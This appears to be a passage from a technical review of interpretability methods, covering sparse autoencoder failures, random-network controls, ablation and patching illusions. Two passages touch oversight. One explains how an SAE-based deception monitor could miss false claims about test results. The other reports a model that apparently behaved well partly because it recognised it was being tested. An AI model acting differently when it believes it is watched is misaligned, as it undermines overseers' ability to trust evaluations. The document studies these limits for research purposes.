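Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a different cause in SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring entries for each input. They tested sensitivity, meaning whether an entry stays active when a text is paraphrased. Entries active on at least half of inputs nearly always stayed active. For entries active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

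They attribute the failures to competition for the k places. An entry that barely ranks in the top k can lose its place when a slight change in wording raises another entry's score. Entries closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Training the SAE to keep the original entries ranked above competing ones on the paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare entries by about nine percentage points.

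The two studies differ on which setting matters. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose slightly when more entries were active at once, while Huang and colleagues found that it fell for rare entries. The studies used different language models, SAEs and ways of rewording the text, so neither result gives a general rule for choosing an SAE. An entry that tracks a particular word may also score poorly because the paraphrase removed that word.

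### Absorption

The training objective causes some missed cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined an SAE entry in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with the letter S. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, was 0.81. The entry was active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model could still name that word's first letter.

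A more specific entry, which responded to forms of the word "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. The team calls this feature absorption. Part of the entry's vector pointed in the "starts with S" direction. When the team removed the entry's contribution, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the vector, removing the rest had no significant effect.

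A small calculation shows why training favours it. Let s be a vector of length one for "starts with S", and let t be another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". On "short", the network's activation is s + t. An SAE with one entry for each vector rebuilds it with two strengths of 1, so a penalty on the sum of the strengths is proportional to 2. Alternatively, the SAE can replace the second entry with

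d = (s + t) / √2

and rebuild the same activation with d alone, at a strength of √2, or 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second has a lower penalty. The "starts with S" entry then stays silent on "short", and its label is wrong for that word. An SAE with a fixed number of active entries benefits too, because it saves a place for something else.

The same incentive exists whenever one feature always implies another, the way "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. First-letter entries tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active entries, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

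Absorption makes it risky to conclude that a concept is absent because the SAE entry labeled with it is inactive. Suppose an SAE has a general entry for deception and a specific one for false claims about test results. The general entry might not activate on those false claims. Someone monitoring only the general entry would miss them, even though the information was present in both the network and the SAE.

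### Dictionaries that disagree

If an SAE entry corresponded to a concept that the network has, another SAE trained on the same network should find it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired the entries of two SAEs to make their vectors as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors, which determine when an entry is active, and once using the decoder vectors, which rebuild the activation. A pair counted as shared if both pairings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

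SAEs with about 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unshared entries still had good labels. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The entry paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often not in English. So a high score shows that a label describes an entry well, but not that the entry is a basic part of the network. A missing entry also doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, because a second SAE may have divided the same activations differently.

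SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the strengths agreed more often than SAEs that keep a fixed number of entries. Smaller dictionaries and longer training also increased agreement. Massive activations account for part of the disagreement, especially among the entries that appear most important.

Dictionary size also changes the entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes by moving entries from a larger one into a smaller one. Some additions improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they held information it had missed. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 entries. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

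Other entries in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined entries, although the network may represent colour and shape separately.

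The team looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts whose labels included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These lists of parts are incomplete, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors. Still, a language model that saw only the parts' labels picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

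Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations. This is a reasonable defence of using labels to explore a model. It does not support the more ambitious hope, which Paulo and Belrose describe, of listing all of a model's features and confirming from the list that the model will never lie.

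### Labels for what a feature does

Labels based on input text don't directly describe a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) proposes describing a feature by the tokens it promotes. One method strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more likely. Another, which needs less computation, compares the feature's vector with the model's output vectors. These descriptions predicted the effects of steering better than input-based labels did, and combining the two worked best overall.

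*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) also starts from the vector instead of from examples. It inserts the vector into a language model's activations and trains the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can then label entries it wasn't trained on, including entries from separately trained SAEs, so researchers don't have to collect examples for each one.

The effect claim is easiest to test for entries that respond to a single word, because the expected output is obvious. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed such entries from SAEs for several language models. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removal significantly lowered the logit of the matching token. But the effects were often small. Only 13% of entries for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1 when removed, and a change of 0.1 alters a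 token's odds by about 10%.

The results also depended on who had trained the SAE. In the collection that Ronge and colleagues studied, the token ended up within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the model made up for the loss. A label can therefore describe an entry's input accurately even when the entry has only a weak effect on the output.

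The effect of steering also depends on its strength. When Ronge and colleagues slightly strengthened an entry labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only when they doubled the change. A label that describes an entry's effect on the output suits only entries with a consistent effect, and Hoang and colleagues' Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis rarely found one.

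### Wishful mnemonics

In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. Such names encouraged both programmers and readers to believe that a program understood something when that had yet to be shown. McDermott suggested renaming the UNDERSTAND procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented understanding. McDermott also argued that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have had a name that described its search method.

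Each SAE entry already has a neutral name, its number. Its label also has a better basis than McDermott's examples, because someone writes it after looking at what the entry does. The label can still mislead if it implies more than this evidence shows. "Active on text about lying" describes a measurement, while "the deception feature" suggests that the entry is active when the model itself deceives someone. An entry could be active on crime novels but inactive when the model lies to a user.

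Anthropic relied on feature labels in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025. The model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers found that SAE features related to fake or suspicious content became more active during training. They then suppressed vectors for evaluation awareness during the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, and Anthropic concluded that these representations contributed to its good behaviour.

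This experiment tested the effect claim, which matters most to the conclusion, but not the match claim. The vectors might miss some cases in which the model recognised a test, so low activity in a detector built from them would not show that the model took the situation to be real. The name may also be too specific. A clumsy phishing email looks fake without being a test of the model, so the intervention could have reduced a general suspicion of the text instead of a belief about being evaluated. Comparing the intervention's effects on suspicious text from ordinary use and on realistic tests would help to distinguish these explanations.

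### New words for model concepts

Some labels may fail because human languages have no word for what the network represents. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for such concepts. In their method, researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector, using examples of the concept.

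In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words. To check an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect on the output. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in a similar way. A person reading such an explanation would misunderstand it, even though it passed the test.

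A new word avoids the associations that come with a word like "deception". But the check on the explanations tests their effect, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same concept when the prompt doesn't contain the word. New words also don't help where existing words are good enough. The coffee entry in layer 29, for example, needs only a more accurate label, such as "the token 'coff'".

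## Tests of whether an explanation holds of the network

Relabeling the coffee entry in layer 29 as "the token 'coff'" is more accurate, but the new label could still be wrong. The claims that a model adds numbers on a circle or that a direction represents refusal could also be wrong. Researchers can test such claims by running the same analysis on a network where the claim can't be true, by using the claim to predict new cases, or by changing activations and comparing the result with what the claim implies.

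### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. If 50,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 2,500 will pass.

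*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which a researcher fits to limited data and then has to test against stated alternatives. The simplest alternative is a random copy of the network. The researcher scores the explanation on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B random copies, and calculates:

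p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies this test to probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to words such as "terrible". The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence of anything BERT learned. BERT may still represent sentiment, and the trained network's advantage over the random ones did grow in later layers.

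As with surrogate data for projections, the choice of control determines what a test can show. To test a probe that predicts the locations of places, the paper kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the trained layers add some information about location, but most of what the probe reads is already in the embeddings.

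The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It also rejects the objection that better methods would make such statistics unnecessary, because many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original embeddings. They also gave the trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, with new noise each time a word occurred.

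They trained SAEs on every version and had a language model label a sample of 100 entries from each. A judge model then used each label to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, so the test can be informative for some models.

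Heap and colleagues suspected that entries from random networks had good labels because they responded to single words. They used entropy to measure how widely each entry spread its activity over tokens. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The trained networks therefore had more complex features, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference.

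Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. A random transformer preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE that finds single-word entries may be describing that information accurately. It would be wrong to credit those entries to training just because their labels score well.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A second control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder vectors, so it couldn't learn the directions from which an SAE rebuilds activations. The second had fixed random encoder vectors, which largely determine when each entry is active. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector could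 change during training, but its cosine with its random starting vector had to stay at 0.8 or more.

| SAE | Variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different types of SAE. The editing score measures whether a change to SAE entries can, for example, move Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.)

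The soft-frozen version also had nearly the same label score as the trained one, 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that position. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction is far larger than chance would produce. The strictly frozen versions are the better controls, and they do clearly worse on both scores in the table.

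The partly frozen SAEs came closer to the fully trained SAE on a test that picks the single best entry for recognising a concept, such as the language of a text. The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. The frozen decoder's score is not very surprising, since the test uses only an entry's activity, which the SAE can still learn when its decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder's score is more damaging. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance.

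Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation mixed about 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing nearly all the features, though TopK's success in the simpler case shows that the method can work. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest requiring new designs to beat the frozen baselines.

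### Predicting new cases

An explanation should also predict data that wasn't used to produce it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data available when it was proposed from how well it predicts later data. The later data can come from the same source or, for a harder test, from a deliberate search for cases that might refute the explanation. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at another dataset, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified models failed mainly on unfamiliar patterns.

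New cases are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them, because cases on which the explanations agree can't settle which is right. Rival explanations are common even for small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that published apparently valid but incompatible accounts of how the same model solved an algorithmic task.

A researcher can also protect a failing explanation by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change to them improves this score:

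log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

If fit and complexity are both measured in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to describe and improves the fit by 3 bits lowers the score by 17. The researcher should therefore treat the failure as evidence against the explanation instead of adding the exception. Complexity is hard to measure for an explanation in ordinary words, but writing down the predictions before looking at the new data has a similar effect.

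### Ablation and backup pathways

Prediction can show that an explanation fits the activations, but testing whether the network uses them takes an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution:

1. Run the network on a set of prompts and record its outputs.
2. Run it again with the component's activation replaced by zero or by its average over many prompts.
3. Compare the change on the task in question with the change on unrelated tasks, and with the effect of ablating other components of similar size.

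When a test replaces a neuron's value, the result depends on the replacement. If the value is always between 9 and 11, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never normally receive, and any damage may come from losing the constant 10. Replacing the value with its average removes only the variation, the part that could carry information about the input.

An ablation that changes nothing can be misleading too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating just one node to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries the input. Someone who ablates only A could conclude that A does nothing, although A alone is enough to produce the correct output.

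The example also shows how more than one explanation can fit perfectly. "The network works through A", "it works through B" and "it works through both" all predict the right output for every input. More data of the same kind would never single one out, so the evidence doesn't identify the explanation in the statistical sense. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the first two are equally simple.

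New interventions can help rule out explanations. If we set A to 0 while X is 1, the output is still 1, so A can't be the only node that matters. If we then set A to 1 while X is 0, the output is again 1, so B can't be the only one either. This leaves only the explanation that includes both nodes. Large networks have far too many components to test every combination this way, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit the evidence.

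In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare these difficulties with older ones in neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silenced a brain region involved in a zebra finch's song, the bird's singing broke down at once. Permanent damage to the same region also disrupted the song, but the song later recovered. The sudden loss of the region had disturbed other circuits, which could work without it once they recovered. In language models, later layers often partly compensate for an ablated attention head, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the network responds.

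Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance from causal role. Damage after an ablation shows that a component matters, but the same damage is consistent with many different roles. To support a claim about the component's role, the researcher has to predict which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

### Patching and replacement

Patching is better suited to such predictions because it inserts a particular value instead of removing one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with facts about landmarks:

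1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably helps to recall the location. A researcher who thinks that a single direction carries the information can patch only that direction. If a is the stored activation, b is the one it would replace, and v is a vector of length one, the patched activation is:

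b + (v·a − v·b)v

The result matches a along v and b in every perpendicular direction.

A third kind of intervention replaces a component with its explanation. For an SAE, the researcher swaps the language model's activations at one layer for the SAE's reconstruction of them and measures how much the model's prediction loss rises. A common score divides this rise by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. For instance, if the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 10.5 with zeros, the reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.2/8, or 2.5%, as much as zeros do.

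Zeros are an easy baseline to beat, though. Setting only LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero damages it badly, so an SAE could get part of a good score just by restoring those few constants. Heap and colleagues add that the score is meaningless for a random network, whose predictions are poor whatever anyone does to its activations. The test also doesn't check the labels. Checking them would require setting each entry's strength from its label alone and seeing whether the model still worked.

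### How patching can activate a dormant direction

Patching a single direction can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. For example, a layer might have two coordinates, of which the next layer reads only the second. The first depends on the prompt, while the second is always zero on ordinary prompts. Prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so the layer contributes nothing to the output in either case.

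Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). The positions of A and B along v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), and the activation becomes:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the next layer responds to it. Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, because the next layer ignores the first and the second is zero for both prompts. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it writes the difference between the prompts from the first coordinate into the second. A researcher who saw only the changed output would conclude that the diagonal carries the information.

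The same thing can happen in a real model, GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model uses the order of the two names. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes this order. They used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that uses gradient descent to find directions along which patching changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

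The search found a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Patching that direction closed 47% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, but patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, slightly widened the gap. Such a contradiction is a warning sign, and checking for it takes one extra run.

The layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later in the network. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where the earlier work suggests the information is. Patching that direction closed 141% of the gap, so the wrong name scored higher on average. After the removal, the patch still closed 128%.

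### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction can have a part with no effect. Failing the removal check would then reflect the geometry and would not be a reason to reject the direction.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and both groups regard its direction, (0, 0, 1), as genuine. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only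 20% of the full rise to 5.

But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Scaled to length one, it gives an output of 5, the full effect, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the ignored part from either direction leaves the same line. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check separates genuine directions from illusory ones. GPT-2's layers are a fairer test because they have hundreds of outputs.

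Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the measurements. The MLP patch closed 47% of the gap but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They prefer interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that this measure compares the network's output with the proposed algorithm's after matching interventions. The patch failed by that standard. In Wu and colleagues' own search, the best direction in the residual stream scored 70% and the best in the MLP layer scored 4%. They also show that a patch can close half the gap by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that partial effects matter, because three components that each closed half the gap could together change the answer.

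Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only insert one answer. The same objection applies to any intervention found by optimisation, so these interventions need testing on new prompts, as probes do.

The two teams disagree about the word "illusion" and which check to use, but both locate the order of the names in the residual stream, not the MLP layer.

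### What discovery scores can identify

Researchers often use correlations to choose which components to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that these correlations generally can't determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose the second coordinate of an activation (x, y) is zero on every natural prompt. A network that outputs x and another that outputs x + 5y then give the same output on all those prompts, so every correlation and every probe is the same for both. But adding 1 to y changes the second network's output by 5 and leaves the first's unchanged.

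The network's gradient gives an estimate of how a small change Δ to an activation h affects an output F. The expected effect is approximately the average of Δ·∇F(h) over the prompts, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with the predictions of probes on SAEs for four models. When ablating a single entry had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did badly partly because they read only the last token, so they predicted no change for entries active elsewhere in the prompt.

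The practical difference can be large. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the SAE entry that one discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the entry ranked 23rd raised that probability from 35% to 40%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but entries selected by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation. The gradient's prediction is local, so it becomes less reliable as the intervention grows.

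Joshi and colleagues place claims of this kind on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from correlations, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in one particular case. A label that predicts when an SAE entry is active is on the first rung, however accurate it is. They also note that interventions can distinguish only between properties that vary separately. If every change a researcher makes alters both sentiment and topic, the researcher can't tell from the results which of the two a direction represents.

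### One claim, tested in order

Suppose a researcher plots a language model's activations on lines of dialogue, sees a cluster of false apologies, flattery and sarcastic thanks, and writes, "this cluster is the model's concept of insincerity." To test the claim, the researcher computes the direction v from the average activation of the other lines to the average activation of the cluster. The researcher then predicts that activations lie further along v when the speaker doesn't mean what they say, and that the model uses v to distinguish insincere lines from sincere ones.

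1. **Is there a cluster?** The researcher projects new lines onto v in the full activation space. A single peak instead of two would refute the claim that insincere lines form a separate group, though v might still carry a matter of degree.
2. **Did the model learn it?** The researcher repeats the analysis on 20 random copies of the network. If even one copy separates the lines as well as the trained model does, p is at least 2/21, or 0.095, and the words alone may explain the separation.
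3. **Does it depend on meaning?** The new test lines are identical in wording, such as "What a lovely surprise", but follow stories that make them sincere or insincere. If v can't tell them apart, the cluster reflects gushing language.
4. **Is it insincerity or something close to it?** The researcher adds honest mistakes, polite refusals, actors reading a script, and plain lies without any flattery. High values on honest mistakes would point to falsehood instead. Low values on plain lies would narrow the claim to sarcasm and flattery.
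5. **Does the model use it?** The researcher replaces each activation's position along v with the average and asks the model, "Does she mean it?" and "Who is she talking to?" If neither answer gets worse, there is no evidence of use, although a backup pathway could be hiding it. If both get equally worse, the direction isn't specific to insincerity.
6. **Does changing it change the judgment?** The researcher patches v from an insincere line into its sincere twin, on pairs that played no part in choosing v. The model should now answer that the speaker doesn't mean it, and still know who is speaking. An unchanged first answer would count against the claim.
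7. **Did the patch create the effect?** The researcher patches the whole layer as well. If that changes nothing while patching v alone does, the patch has probably activated a dormant direction.
8. **Is the description enough?** The researcher sets the position along v using only people's ratings of how insincere each line is. If the model's judgments become much worse than with the original values, the direction carries something that the word "insincerity" leaves out.
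9. **Is it *the* concept?** With v held at its average, the researcher looks for other directions and layers that still allow the model to judge sincerity. Finding one would refute the word "the", even if the claim had passed every other test.

If the claim fails one step, a weaker version can still be true. A direction that passes the first four steps but fails the fifth may still be a useful detector of insincere text, but the researcher should stop calling it the model's concept.

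Steps 1, 3 and 4 take little computation because they need only recorded activations, though someone has to write and check the matched stories. Step 2 needs the network's architecture and a way to run it with random weights, but no training. The remaining steps require changing activations while the model runs, and the gradient method also requires a backward pass through the weights. People who can reach a model only through its text interface can't run any of these tests unless the provider gives them access to activations. The frozen-dictionary control, which would apply if the claim were about an SAE entry, takes the most computation. Training each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor.
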